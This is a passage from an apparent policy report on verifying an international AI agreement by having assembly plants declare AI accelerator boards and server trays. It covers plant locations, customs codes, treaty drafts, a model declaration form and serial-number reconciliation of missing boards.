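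Revenue is also a bad substitute for a count. In the second quarter of 2026, revenue from GPU servers was 28% higher than a year earlier, although vendors shipped 11% fewer of them. The average price had risen by 44%, to about $170,200, which Stolarski and colleagues attribute mainly to the cost and scarcity of memory and other components. Vendors may not have shipped fewer accelerators, though, since one server can contain more of them than another.

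Even estimates of the number of servers vary by source. Dividing IDC's revenue figure by its average price gives about 513,000 GPU servers for that quarter, an annual rate of roughly two million. In April, TrendForce expected slightly more than two million AI servers of all kinds in 2026, over 70% of them GPU systems. The two firms probably define an AI server differently.

### Where the plants are

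Company-wide numbers are too broad to guide an inspector. Foxconn has more than 240 sites in 24 countries, including 50 locations in 18 American states, according to Taiwan News (2026). It also makes iPhones and many other products, so most of these sites probably never handle an accelerator.

Foxconn's investment plans narrow the search. The company says it will keep expanding in Taiwan, the United States, Mexico and Vietnam, and names Texas, Wisconsin, Ohio and California as the American locations. The Straits Times' *Taiwan’s Foxconn bullish on outlook but warns about supply chain tightness* (2026) describes factories under construction in Mexico and Texas that will make AI servers for Nvidia, and Mexico News Daily reports a very large one near Guadalajara. Foxconn may soon assemble servers in Europe as well. In June 2026 it and the French computer company Bull announced that they would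 build systems based on the Vera Rubin NVL72 there (Chen, 2026, *Bull and Foxconn to build Nvidia's latest AI servers in Europe*).

The table combines these announcements with the locations on Wiwynn's map of its operations. Dashes mark entries without a figure for capacity or investment.

| Country | Firm and place | Work | Capacity or investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Wiwynn, Tainan | Boards and chassis | – |
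| Taiwan | Foxconn, several possible sites | AI servers, stage unclear | – |
| Mexico | Foxconn, near Guadalajara | AI servers, stage unclear | – |
| Mexico | Inventec, Ciudad Juárez | Servers, stage unclear | US$450 million planned |
| Mexico | Wiwynn | Trays and racks | – |
| United States | Foxconn, in Texas, Wisconsin, Ohio and California | Racks, other stages unclear | 2,000 racks a week in 2026, possibly for the whole company |
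| Malaysia | Wiwynn, Johor Bahru | Boards, trays and racks | – |
| Vietnam | Foxconn | Product and stage unclear | – |
| Czechia | Wiwynn | Trays and racks | – |

This first list includes no plants in Thailand and none belonging to Quanta or Wistron, despite the importance of both companies. The stage of production is often unclear because companies tend to announce "AI server" factories without describing the work, which might be soldering boards or only bolting finished trays into racks. The Mexican government could find out by asking Foxconn, but an outsider would have to infer it from equipment orders, job postings and shipping records.

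The capacity figures are the weakest part of the table. Even a correct figure gives only a plant's maximum output, and parts shortages can keep actual output well below it. Liu said in late 2026 that customers had booked all of Foxconn's AI server capacity for at least the next 18 months, so any idle lines are more likely to result from parts shortages than from a lack of orders. The Straits Times reports that Foxconn was short of chips, memory and other key components in November, and *Arm-based servers take the lead in 4Q26 growth* (Lee and Li, 2026) reports supply constraints on Vera Rubin.

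### What customs records add

Customs records can show that a country assembles servers before anyone has identified the plants. Most countries classify goods under the Harmonized System, whose first six digits mean the same thing everywhere. de Soyres, Haag and colleagues (2026), in *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom*, use three of its codes to follow AI hardware:

- 8471.50 includes complete servers, such as Nvidia's DGX.
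- 8471.80 includes the baseboards that carry several accelerators inside a server.
- 8473.30 covers parts and accessories, including graphics cards.

Governments apply these codes differently, which makes it hard to use them to separate boards from servers and track the stages of assembly. In July 2025 the United States and Taiwan both recorded about $13 billion of trade with each other under the three codes combined. American records put most of it under the code for servers, while Taiwanese records put more under the other two. Adding the codes together removes this discrepancy, but the total doesn't distinguish boards from servers and includes a good deal of equipment unrelated to AI.

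The United States has a separate trade code for GPUs, but de Soyres and colleagues found far less trade under it than TSMC's production for Nvidia would suggest. They think this is because many GPUs enter the country inside graphics cards or servers. Counting only trade under the GPU code would miss most of what an assembly declaration is meant to count.

The records show that assembly moves quickly between countries. China's share of American purchases of computer equipment fell from 60.4% in 2017 to 2% in the first half of 2026, and Taiwan and Mexico took its place. Mexico News Daily, citing the Mexican bank Banamex, gives Taiwan 36% of American server imports in the first half of 2026 and Mexico 34.5%. In February, Taiwan still supplied 45% of American imports of computer equipment, according to Opportimes (2026). Mexico overtook it in May and supplied nearly 40% of servers in the second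 quarter.

Vietnam and Thailand are smaller suppliers, but they are large enough to be worth searching for assemblers. In 2025 the United States imported $251 billion of computers and related equipment, including $33.8 billion from Vietnam and $20.8 billion from Thailand, according to another article in Opportimes (2026). These figures include ordinary computers and accessories, so they don't prove that either country assembles accelerators.

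Tariffs are one reason for the changes. The Rio Times' *Mexico's Computer Exports Surged 145% to $85 Billion in 2025* (2026) gives an average American tariff of 0.45% on Mexican electronics and 10.53% on Chinese ones. A change in trade policy could move assembly again. But the firms that assemble the hardware have changed less than the countries where they do it. Banamex describes Mexico as an assembly base for Taiwanese manufacturers, with design and coordination still in Asia. A search that follows the firms should need less revision than one that starts from a fixed list of countries.

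Regional data can help narrow the search for individual plants. The Rio Times places the new AI server plants in the Mexican states of Chihuahua (which includes Ciudad Juárez) and Jalisco (which includes Guadalajara). According to Mexico News Daily's *Mexico’s soaring tech exports have taken the lead over the automotive sector*, Baja California accounts for another 13% of Mexico's technology exports, Tamaulipas for 7% and Nuevo León for 5%. Mexican officials might look in those three states for less publicized server plants.

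The dollar values are much less reliable than the trend. Mexico News Daily reports first-half server exports to the United States of $72.2 billion from Taiwan and $60.4 billion from Mexico. At the shares given above, Taiwan's figure implies total American imports of about $201 billion, while Mexico's implies about $175 billion. S&P Global Market Intelligence's *Picture This* (2026) puts Mexico's server exports to all countries at $82.9 billion for the same six months. About 94% of such exports went to the United States over the preceding year, and at that rate the United States would have received roughly $78 billion.

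Sources also differ on dates. Channel Insider's *Taiwanese Server Makers Turn Mexico Into a Major US AI Hub* (2026) gives $46.9 billion for Mexico's sales to the United States in the first five months of the year, while IELP Blog's *Implications of Increasing Mexican Exports of AI Data Servers* (2026) gives the same amount for seven months. Five is more plausible, because Banamex's figures put Mexico's total at $60.4 billion by the end of June. Errors of this size don't change which countries an inspector should look at, but they rule out using trade values to check how many boards a plant made.

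Some hardware also appears in the records more than once. Mexico imported $28.4 billion of servers from Taiwan in the first half of 2026, compared with $15.1 billion in all of 2025. Some of these were probably trays that Mexican plants installed in racks and sent on to the United States. If all of them were, they would account for about a third of the value of Mexico's server exports.

Trade data misses servers that are assembled in the country where they are used. If a plant in Texas builds a rack for a Texan data centre, customs officers see only the imported parts. As Foxconn expands in the United States, American import figures will cover a smaller share of the servers that American data centres install.

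### Assembly in China

China is the largest gap in this evidence. Its plants now supply very few servers to the United States, and a server that stays in China leaves no export record. China exported $150.7 billion of computers in 2025, according to The Rio Times, but that total includes far more than AI servers.

IDC's sales figures give a partial view. IEIT Systems, a Chinese server maker formerly called Inspur, had worldwide revenue of $4.0 billion in the second quarter of 2026, about 2.4% of the world market. That was 8% less than a year earlier, although the Chinese server market grew 43% to $26.4 billion. Even if IEIT had made all its sales in China, it would have supplied only 15% of that market, compared with at most 21% in the first quarter. Other companies must have supplied the rest and accounted for all of the market's growth.

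Huawei is an obvious company to investigate, because it designs the Ascend accelerators that many Chinese companies use in place of Nvidia's. IDC doesn't include it among the five vendors it ranks individually, and even Huawei's sales figures wouldn't identify the plants that mount Ascend chips on boards. To find those plants, a searcher could look through Chinese companies' stock-exchange filings, local government announcements and public tenders for Ascend servers. The seller named in a tender might have bought its boards from Huawei or from a contractor, so the searcher would still have to check which stages of assembly happen at each site, as with a factory in Mexico.

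Without that work, any list of Chinese assemblers would mostly reflect which firms are well known abroad. Information about their customers is also incomplete. De Soyres and colleagues treat the available figures for China's AI computing capacity as a lower bound, so an outside analyst couldn't easily estimate the output of the plants missing from the list by counting accelerators in data centres.

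### How many plants would cover 90% of output?

No public register shows how many plants assemble AI servers and accelerator boards, but a rough estimate can show whether inspectors would face dozens or thousands. The illustrative calculation below multiplies an assumed number of firms by an assumed number of plants per firm. It measures output in accelerators, including custom chips and Chinese ones.

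| Stage | Firms needed | Plants per firm | Plants for about 90% of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board assembly (L6) | 5–8 | 2–4 | 10–32 |
| Tray assembly (L10) | 6–12 | 3–5 | 18–60 |
| Rack integration (L11) | 12–25 | 3–5 | 36–125 |

The figure for board assembly includes Wistron and Foxconn, plus several firms that assemble boards for custom, AMD and Chinese accelerators. The figure for tray assembly also includes Quanta and some of the companies that work without automated lines. The upper figure for rack assembly is 25 firms, slightly below the 29 companies on Nvidia's Vera Rubin list, because not all of those companies assemble hardware.

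Estimates of the number of plants per firm are mostly guesswork. Wiwynn has two locations for boards and three for trays and racks, which gives the lower end of each range. Foxconn probably has more, since its planned expansion covers four American states and three other countries. If one of its campuses contains several factories, an inspector might have to count each as a separate plant.

The three totals overlap because some sites, such as Wiwynn's in Johor Bahru, do all three kinds of work, so inspectors covering every stage would visit fewer sites than the sum of the rows. The estimate for boards is the most reliable, but the number of firms it is based on still depends on an account from February 2026 and on assumptions about China.

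The assumption about China could matter more than any other. China accounted for about 16% of the world's server revenue in the second quarter of 2026. If its share of accelerators is similar and Chinese plants assemble most of the servers sold there, even a complete list of plants outside China would cover only about 84% of world output.

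## Choosing which production step to declare

A treaty could require states to report numbers from any of six stages: chip plants, packaging and memory plants, board lines, tray lines, rack lines and data centres. The early stages involve few firms and are very hard to copy, while the later ones are closer to the machines the treaty would restrict.

### Six places to count

The times and costs in this table are rough, illustrative estimates. They assume a government that wants enough capacity for a large AI project and is willing to pay more than a company would. The numbers of firms for boards, trays and racks are the earlier estimates of how many firms make about 90% of output.

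| Place | Firms | Building a substitute | What a count shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip fabrication | TSMC makes most advanced chips | Many years, over $10 billion | Wafers and dies, by customer | How many dies work, and who ends up with them |
| Packaging and HBM | TSMC leads in packaging, three main HBM makers | Years, billions of dollars | Finished accelerators and memory stacks | Accelerators without HBM, and where accelerators go |
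| Board assembly (L6) | 5–8 | Up to a year, tens of millions of dollars | Accelerators mounted on boards | Loose accelerators, and where boards go |
| Tray assembly (L10) | 6–12 | Weeks to months, a few million dollars | Working servers, often with the buyer | Boards not yet in trays |
| Rack integration (L11) | 12–25 | Months, tens of millions of dollars | Complete systems, often with the destination | Servers sold without racks |
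| Data centre | Thousands | One to two years for a large site, much less for a few racks | Accelerators ready for use | Hidden sites and stored hardware |

Chip plants are the hardest to copy. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, TSMC made more than 90% of the world's advanced chips as of 2023. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) puts the number of plants that make cutting-edge AI chips at fewer than 20. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the finest circuits, and export controls keep them out of China. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, doesn't expect China to produce its own until after 2030.

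Memory is a similar obstacle. Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is about two generations behind the best, and Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei used only Chinese HBM, its output of computing power could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

A chip plant's count is hard to convert into accelerators, though. Suppose 60 Rubin-sized dies fit on a wafer and between 60% and 80% of them work. At two dies per GPU, 10,000 wafers would then produce 180,000 to 240,000 GPUs. Companies can also store dies for a long time before using them. Huawei stockpiled foreign wafers and memory in 2024 and 2025, and in Epoch AI's model it uses up the last of them in 2026. A packaging plant's figures avoid most of these problems because they are counts of finished accelerators.

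Counting accelerators in data centres, by contrast, shows which ones are ready for use, but there are far more places to look. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI's public catalogue of large data centres covers only 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. A government with legal powers could find many more, since Epoch AI looked only for large sites and used only public sources. Epoch AI also traced 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that own them. But satellites can reliably find data centres only above about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's older H100 accelerators.

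Racks are an awkward unit because the number of accelerators in each varies. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 spreads 384 accelerators over 16 racks, an average of 24 each. An NVL72 rack holds 72, and Nvidia's planned Kyber rack will hold 144. A declaration of 1,000 racks could therefore mean 24,000 accelerators or 144,000.

### How hard is assembly to copy?

Huang's figure of two hours falling to five minutes has circulated in several versions, which don't all describe the same job. Chu and colleagues apply it to assembling a compute tray, while Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO confirms Vera Rubin NVL72 is now in production* calls it installation time. StorageReview gives about 100 minutes for a tray of the previous generation and an 18-fold improvement, or between five and six minutes for the new one. Huang said in a March 2026 keynote that installing a system had gone from two days to two hours (NVIDIA,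 *Transcript*, 2026). The tray figures agree fairly well, but they probably all come from Nvidia.

Faster assembly matters less for a treaty than it seems to. A hypothetical secret plant that builds 100 NVL72 racks a month, containing 7,200 accelerators, has to assemble 1,800 trays. At two hours each, that takes 3,600 hours, or about 23 workbenches in use for 160 hours a month. At five minutes each, one workbench would be enough. Building Rubin trays by hand presumably takes somewhere between the two, so even the slow method wouldn't stop a determined government.

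Getting the boards would be harder. The same plant would need 3,600 a month, which it would have to buy from one of the few firms that make them or solder itself. A factory that makes ordinary server boards already has suitable machines, but accelerator boards leave less room for error. Chu and colleagues report that a Rubin board draws about 4,800 watts. One large cold plate covers the whole board. Liquid metal carries heat from the GPUs to the plate, and a layer of gold keeps the liquid metal from corroding the copper.

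Mistakes would be expensive. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's previous top accelerator, the B300, costs roughly $40,000, so ruining a board with two of them would waste about $80,000. If the secret plant ruined one board in ten and couldn't repair any, it would lose 720 accelerators a month, worth about $29 million. A government might accept that loss even though a company would not. Scher and Thiergart warn against assuming that states are limited to the methods companies use to save money.

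Liquid cooling adds work at the later stages too. The previous generation's trays used liquid for about 85% of their cooling and fans for the rest, but Rubin trays have no fans, so a plant can't run them at full power without a coolant supply. The thousands of copper cables at the back of the rack also cause faults. A builder who found the full rack too difficult could use Nvidia's eight-GPU server design instead.

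Testing requires a lot of electricity, though probably not enough to reveal the plant. Assuming each rack takes two days to test, about seven would be running at any time. At 220 kilowatts each, they would draw about 1.5 megawatts, well below the 10 megawatts at which satellites reliably find data centres.

A secret assembly plant is easier to build than an advanced chip plant. It doesn't depend on a machine that only one company can make, and much of its equipment is ordinary electronics machinery. But it can't easily replace its supply of accelerators, so counting them at assembly is useful as long as someone also knows how many the packaging plants have shipped.

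### What AI treaty proposals say about production

Several proposed AI agreements would monitor chip production, but they contain very little about assembling servers. The most detailed text is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence.

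Under Article VI of that draft, an international technical body would coordinate the tracking of every new AI chip from the chip plant until someone installs it in a declared facility. The article lists the activities to monitor as making HBM and logic chips, testing, packaging and "assembly". If monitoring a plant isn't feasible, the plant would have to stop making AI chips. A note in brackets leaves the exact list to an annex that nobody has written yet. The accompanying commentary mentions server assembly once, as an example of a step that follows fabrication. Neither the article nor its commentary distinguishes boards from trays or racks.

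Scher and Thiergart propose a register of important production sites and a chain of custody, in which firms document each transfer and storage period as components move along the supply chain. An assembler would presumably have to keep such records, but Scher and Thiergart don't single out server assembly in their entries on chip production, and they leave the details of production tracking to future work.

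Two other proposals have similar gaps. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would make the last recorded holder of a missing chip responsible for its loss and have inspectors audit a random selection of suppliers between the chip plant and the data centre. These rules would give an assembler a strong reason to keep good records. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would register each powerful chip when it is manufactured and give it a cryptographic identifier, so that a central registry could track its owner and location. A board maker could then report the identifiers of the chips on each board.

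In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from Oxford University's Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues argue that strict control of even one part of the AI value chain can be useful. They reason that it can limit who takes part in later stages and make those stages easier to check. Their least speculative example is control of AI hardware and the technology for making it, but most of the value chain they discuss consists of training and using AI models. Their argument supports controlling hardware but doesn't show that assembly is the right stage, especially since a state could copy a server tray assembly line much more easily than a chip plant.

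Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, including MIRI's draft and the Oxford report. Six would track chip production, and three would inspect chip plants. The comparison has no separate category for server assembly.

### Would counting chips be enough?

Koopmanschap and Barten also give the best argument for leaving assembly out. They would track each new accelerator through fabrication, testing, packaging and installation in a monitored data centre. Countries would normally refuse to transfer chips outside the system, and any chip plant that inspectors couldn't track would have to stop production. They consider this technically sufficient because there are so few advanced chip plants, packaging plants and HBM makers.

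If the system worked perfectly, an assembly declaration would add little. An assembler can't create an accelerator, so a government that knew where every accelerator was would already know which ones were on the assembler's boards. Inspectors would also have fewer plants to visit. However, Koopmanschap and Barten assess only technical feasibility, not the legal and commercial problems of running such a system.

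A count at the chip plant can be accurate without showing who the chips are for, as happened with TSMC and Huawei. American sanctions stopped Huawei from using TSMC. According to TechSpot, citing Reuters, Huawei then gave its design to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, which passed it to TSMC. TSMC made the chip, apparently without knowing whom it was for, and a matching one was found inside Huawei's Ascend 910B accelerator. Sophgo denies any connection with Huawei. The Japan Times (2025) reported that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more to settle the American investigation.

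heise's *TSMC faces billion-dollar US fine for alleged chip deliveries to Huawei* cites an estimate by Lennart Heim, then at the RAND Corporation, that TSMC made nearly three million chips matching the design. According to CSIS, Huawei allegedly obtained more than two million chips through front companies. The newer Ascend 910C contains two such dies, so two to three million would be enough for 1 to 1.5 million accelerators if none were faulty. For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced 800,000 accelerators in 2025.

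Physical evidence came later, when the research firm TechInsights took apart several 910Cs. It found dies from TSMC and older memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, as reported in Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025).

If TSMC had been declaring its output at the time, it could have reported the right number of dies and named Sophgo as the customer. Supporters of upstream counting could fairly reply that weak controls were to blame. Under the system Koopmanschap and Barten describe, Sophgo would have had to show where each chip went. TSMC could also have examined the design more closely, and the United States later required chipmakers to check such customers more carefully.

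An assembly declaration might have provided a second warning. Suppose China had joined an agreement and declared boards carrying 800,000 Ascend 910Cs, which contain 1.6 million dies. If Chinese chip plants had declared only 400,000 working dies, the other 1.2 million would have to have come from abroad or from old stock. But a government that wanted to hide the foreign dies could also leave some boards out of its declaration, so the comparison would expose them only if the government failed to make its two reports match.

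Upstream counting also depends on recognising an AI chip. The commentary on MIRI's draft suggests looking for large amounts of HBM, among other features, but some accelerators now do without it. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million accelerators in 2026 and that half of them will be the Ascend 950PR, which seems to use slower, more widely available memory. Nvidia sells racks of Groq chips, which help AI models run faster using 500 megabytes of memory built into each chip. Nvidia also designed its Rubin CPX accelerator to use ordinary graphics memory, though by February 2026 it was considering versions with HBM. Counting HBM stacks would miss accelerators without HBM, but counting boards could include them because they still need a board to supply power and data.

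### What should count as assembly?

MIRI's draft leaves its definitions to an annex, so someone would still have to write one for assembly. An illustrative version might read:

- Board assembly means attaching one or more accelerators to a circuit board that supplies them with power and data.
- Tray assembly means installing one or more accelerator boards in a chassis that can work as a server, or as part of one, once it has power, cooling and a network connection.

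This wording describes the work without the terms L6 and L10, which manufacturers use differently. It also doesn't depend on how finished the board is, which changed when Rubin's cold plates moved from the tray stage to the board stage. The broad sense of "chassis" covers the computing units in Nvidia's Kyber rack, which someone might argue aren't trays because they slide in vertically.

The definition also needs a test for what counts as an accelerator. Scher and Thiergart borrow the criteria in American export controls, which consider a chip's total performance, its performance relative to its size and whether the seller markets it for data centres. The marketing test is the weakest, since a company can change how it markets a chip. Designers can get around a performance limit for each chip by using more chips that are weaker. Huawei already makes up for weaker accelerators by linking more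 of them together. Adding a performance limit for the whole board would make the chip limit harder to get around.

Custom accelerators, including those that Google and Amazon design for their own data centres, should count in the same way as Nvidia's. A rule that applied only to boards for sale could miss many of them.

Repairs are harder to classify. Suppose a plant makes 1,000 boards with two accelerators each, and 50 come back with one dead accelerator, which a repair shop replaces. Reporting the repaired boards as new would raise the total to 1,050 although only 1,000 boards exist, while reporting nothing would leave 50 new accelerators unrecorded. The shop should report the repairs separately, along with how many accelerators it installed and removed. A shop that replaces only a faulty power connector doesn't need to report the repair.

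The 50 dead accelerators should also stay in the records, because a shop could falsely report working ones as broken. Article V of MIRI's draft treats broken chips as working until the technical body certifies their destruction, and bans salvaging parts without permission. The same rule would suit refurbishers, who might otherwise combine parts from several discarded boards into one that works.

Data centre technicians also replace boards and trays, so a literal reading of the definition could require every large data centre to be declared as a factory. According to heise, Nvidia says technicians can replace one of the rack's switch trays in six minutes, down from 100, while the system keeps running. A sensible rule would exempt replacements that don't increase the number of accelerators installed at the site. A data centre that bought 100 two-GPU boards and 50 empty chassis and built 50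 extra trays would have added 200 accelerators, so it should report tray assembly.

An agreement would still need a record of these replacements. MIRI's draft requires a register of large clusters, with serial numbers where available, to be updated at least every 90 days, which would probably be frequent enough. The draft has a stricter rule for moving chips between sites, requiring 14 days' notice and approval before each transfer, so a data centre with no spare trays could wait two weeks for a replacement.

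A company may have good reasons not to reveal that it is testing a new accelerator, so a rule could count every prototype but let the company list it as an "unreleased model", without a name or technical details. This would be better than exempting small numbers of prototypes. The first few boards matter little to a treaty, but an exemption could cover more computing power as accelerators improve. MIRI's draft doesn't require monitoring of clusters with the computing power of 16 H100s or fewer. By Epoch AI's estimates, the accelerators that Nvidia makes in 2026 average about four H100s each, so four of them, or one tray, would roughly reach that limit.

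When one firm makes the boards and another builds the trays, each should report only its own work. The duty to report should fall on whoever operates the plant, because Nvidia may own the boards between the two steps. If Wistron solders 10,000 boards and Quanta puts them into 5,000 trays, Wistron reports 10,000 boards, and Quanta reports 5,000 trays and the 10,000 boards it used. A plant that does both steps should report both numbers, even if the boards never leave the building.

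### Boards, trays or both?

Board assembly is the better choice if states will accept only one count. It has the fewest plants of the three assembly stages, and an accelerator normally goes through it only once. It is also the first step after packaging that a different company may carry out, so its numbers are easy to compare with the packaging plant's. A secret tray plant would still need boards, and an honest board maker's records would show the shipments, though they might name only the first buyer.

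The main argument for counting trays is that they are much closer to usable computers than boards are. A tray maker usually knows the customer and tests each server, so it can read the serial numbers of the accelerators inside. Tray counts also include boards from countries outside the agreement. If a member state imported 20,000 such boards, each with two accelerators, and built them into 10,000 trays, a declaration limited to board assembly would leave out all 40,000 accelerators. The weakness is that a firm trying to avoid the count could build trays almost anywhere, or sell boards for the customer to install.

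Declaring both steps would require inspectors to cover the tray plants as well as the board plants, but they could then compare two sets of figures, often from different companies and countries. If Taiwan reported sending 8,000 Rubin boards to Mexico and Mexico reported building 3,500 trays from them, with two boards in each, inspectors would know to ask about the other 1,000 boards. This seems worth the extra work, at least for large plants. It would help less with a company like Foxconn, which makes both boards and trays and could adjust the two figures to match. For those boards, inspectors would also need the packaging plants' shipping records.

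## Writing the declaration and checking that the numbers add up

No treaty sets out a form for an assembly declaration, so the entry below is an illustration. It describes a fictional tray plant in Ruritania, the imaginary country in the IAEA's sample forms, and the plant's figures are illustrative throughout. The IAEA's form for nuclear manufacturing has no column for where a plant gets its parts or sends its products, but its export form includes the name and address of the company that will use the goods. This entry combines the two forms.

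### A model entry

| Field | Entry for 1 January to 31 March 2027 |
|---|---|
| Operator | Harbour Electronics Ltd., plant code T-04 |
| Address | Building 4, 60 Dock Road, Pointsmore, Ruritania |
| Level | Tray assembly (L10) |
| Product | Compute tray for an NVL72 rack, with two boards and four accelerators |
| Capacity | About 50,000 trays a quarter |
| Output | 43,200 trays |
| Source of boards | 90,000 boards from Union Circuits, Exportania |
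| Destination of trays | 36,000 to Gorgon Racks, Industralia; 7,200 to Pointsmore Integration, Ruritania |
| Managed access | Test hall and one customer's private production line |

For simplicity, every tray that the plant finished in the quarter also left it.

The operator is the firm that runs the plant, since it keeps the records and can answer questions about them. The address is that of the building itself, and the plant's code should stay the same in every report. Chemical plants have similar codes under the treaty that bans chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty, asks states in its *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2013) to use the codes consistently so that its staff can recognise plants they already know. A firm would probably accept these fields, though it might worry about theft. At Epoch AI's estimate of $40,000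 for Nvidia's previous top accelerator, a storeroom with 4,900 boards would hold accelerators worth about $390 million.

An official can use the level and product fields to calculate how many accelerators the declared trays contain. The plant's 43,200 trays hold four accelerators each, or 172,800 in total, while the same number of eight-GPU servers would hold twice as many. Firms would object to describing unannounced products, so, as with prototypes, the entry could say only "unreleased model" and give the number of accelerators per tray.

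Capacity helps show whether a plant could be making more than it reports. Harbour Electronics uses about 86% of its capacity, which is unremarkable. If it reported 15,000 trays while running every line day and night, inspectors would want an explanation. The firm might fear that customers would demand lower prices if they learned of idle lines. Capacity depends on how many shifts people work, so the form should ask how many shifts the figure assumes.

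A declaration has to include output for anyone to check that its numbers add up, but rivals could use that figure to estimate market shares, and investors could trade on it. The OPCW asks for less detail about chemicals on its Schedule 3, many of which industry uses in large quantities. A plant that makes one reports only which of five ranges its annual production falls in, such as 10,000 to 100,000 tonnes. If Harbour Electronics reported "10,000 to 100,000 trays", nobody could check whether its numbers add up. It would be better to borrow from the OPCW's forms, which have a confidentiality mark for each answer and show which answers other governments will see. An AI agency could receive the exact output and pass on only a range.

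Firms would probably object most to declaring where boards come from and where trays go, but outside checks depend on those fields. An order for 36,000 trays could reveal that a customer is building a data centre with 144,000 accelerators, perhaps months before the customer announces it. The plant may know only which company will put the trays into racks, so it would declare the next recipient rather than the final user. The rack plant would then declare where it sends the racks.

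The assembler uses the last field to warn inspectors that some areas will need managed access. The IAEA makes this note optional. An assembler might be tempted to list the whole building, so an AI form should ask for particular rooms and a reason for each.

A plant that made nothing should still report zero. An assembler's figures will be different every quarter, so a missing report can't mean "no change" the way it does in the IAEA's manufacturing updates. The IAEA's export rule is a better model because a state with no exports must still send a form marked "Nothing to declare".

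### Balancing the boards

A unit balance checks whether the plant's own figures agree with what is in the building. It counts boards, including any inside unfinished trays.

| Item | Boards |
|---|---|
| Opening stock | 2,000 |
| Received | + 90,000 |
| Shipped in 43,200 trays | − 86,400 |
| Scrapped | − 500 |
| Expected closing stock | 5,100 |
| Counted closing stock | 4,900 |
| Missing | 200 |

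The plant has shipped enough trays for 2,400 racks and cannot account for 200 boards, or 0.22% of the boards it received. Those 200 boards carry 400 GPUs, enough for about 5.6 racks. Ten plants with the same gap every quarter would fail to account for 16,000 GPUs a year, or about 222 racks.

A gap at even one plant matters if a treaty covers small clusters. The missing boards carry about a hundred times as many accelerators as the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow in an unmonitored cluster.

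The agency should also keep a running total of the gaps. Harbour Electronics will start the next quarter with 4,900 boards on its books, so the missing 200 will no longer affect the calculation. If this happens in four quarters, each gap will look small, but the plant will have lost 800 boards. Honest counting mistakes should produce surpluses as well as shortages, so repeated shortages are more suspicious than a single one of the same size.

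### Why serial numbers change the problem

Nuclear inspectors have to tolerate some gaps because nobody can measure uranium perfectly. It often comes as a powder, liquid or gas, so a plant weighs it and analyses samples, and each measurement is slightly wrong. Suppose a fuel plant received 90,000 kilograms in a quarter, its measurements could be off by 0.3%, and 200 kilograms seemed to be missing. Measurement error alone could account for 270 kilograms, so there might not be any uranium missing.

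Each board has a serial number, so the plant can account for boards one by one. It makes one list of the serial numbers of boards it had at the start or received, and another of those it shipped, scrapped or still has. A computer then removes every number that is on both lists. Any numbers left on the first list belong to missing boards, and any left on the second belong to boards that entered the plant without a record.

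Checking serial numbers can give a different result from a simple count. For example, Harbour Electronics might be missing 260 boards and have 60 others that it never recorded receiving. The unit balance would show only the net shortfall of 200, but with serial numbers, inspectors could ask about each of the 320 boards.

The list should link each board to the identifiers of its two GPUs. Otherwise a repair shop could replace working GPUs with broken ones, and the board's number would still match.

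Several proposals would put such information in an international registry. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) considers a registry that follows each chip from fabrication to destruction feasible in the near term, and compares it to the accounts that states keep of nuclear material. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* would have chip producers, sellers and resellers report transfers to a registry. A contract assembler may be none of these, so unless the rules name assemblers explicitly, the registry might not record the time chips spend with them.

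Labels are also easy to copy. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes an American indictment of three men affiliated with Supermicro for allegedly conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme used non-working replica servers with serial-number stickers to fool inspectors. Avellar and Grunewald suggest checking serial numbers as a first screen, then confirming the chip's identity electronically. Each advanced AI chip contains a unique cryptographic key that it can use to identify itself when powered on. A tray plant already powers on its trays for testing, so it could save this proof with the test results. For boards in storage, inspectors could ask the plant to power on a random sample.

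### Innocent reasons for a gap

A shortage of 200 boards has many possible explanations, most of them dull. Each should leave some trace that inspectors can look for.

| Cause | Effect on the count | Evidence that it is innocent | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant sends faulty boards back to the supplier but doesn't record it | Shortage | Supplier records the same serial numbers arriving | Supplier never receives them |
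| Customer returns boards and the plant doesn't record it | Surplus | Plant's old shipping records list the same boards | Plant never shipped those boards |
| Staff leave boards at a repair bench out of the count | Shortage | Staff can show the boards | Same boards stay "in repair" for several quarters |
| Clerk records a shipment in the wrong quarter | Shortage or surplus | Same serial numbers appear in the next report | Numbers never appear |
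| Plant records boards as received while they are in transit | Shortage | Carrier's records and a later arrival scan | Boards arrive elsewhere, or not at all |
| Plant destroys boards without recording it | Shortage | Remains with readable identifiers | No remains, or far more scrap than at similar plants |

Returns alone could be larger than the gap. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 GPUs at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, in the United States, where staff replaced about 0.45% of them a year. Harbour Electronics currently ships 691,200 GPUs a year. At the same replacement rate, about 3,100 of those would need replacing each year, or nearly 800 a quarter. The real number could be quite different, because the study covered older GPUs and many faulty boards would go to a repair shop instead of the plant. But if 200 unrecorded returns arrived in the same quarter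 that someone stole 200 boards, the unit balance would show no gap, and only the serial numbers would show that the boards were different.

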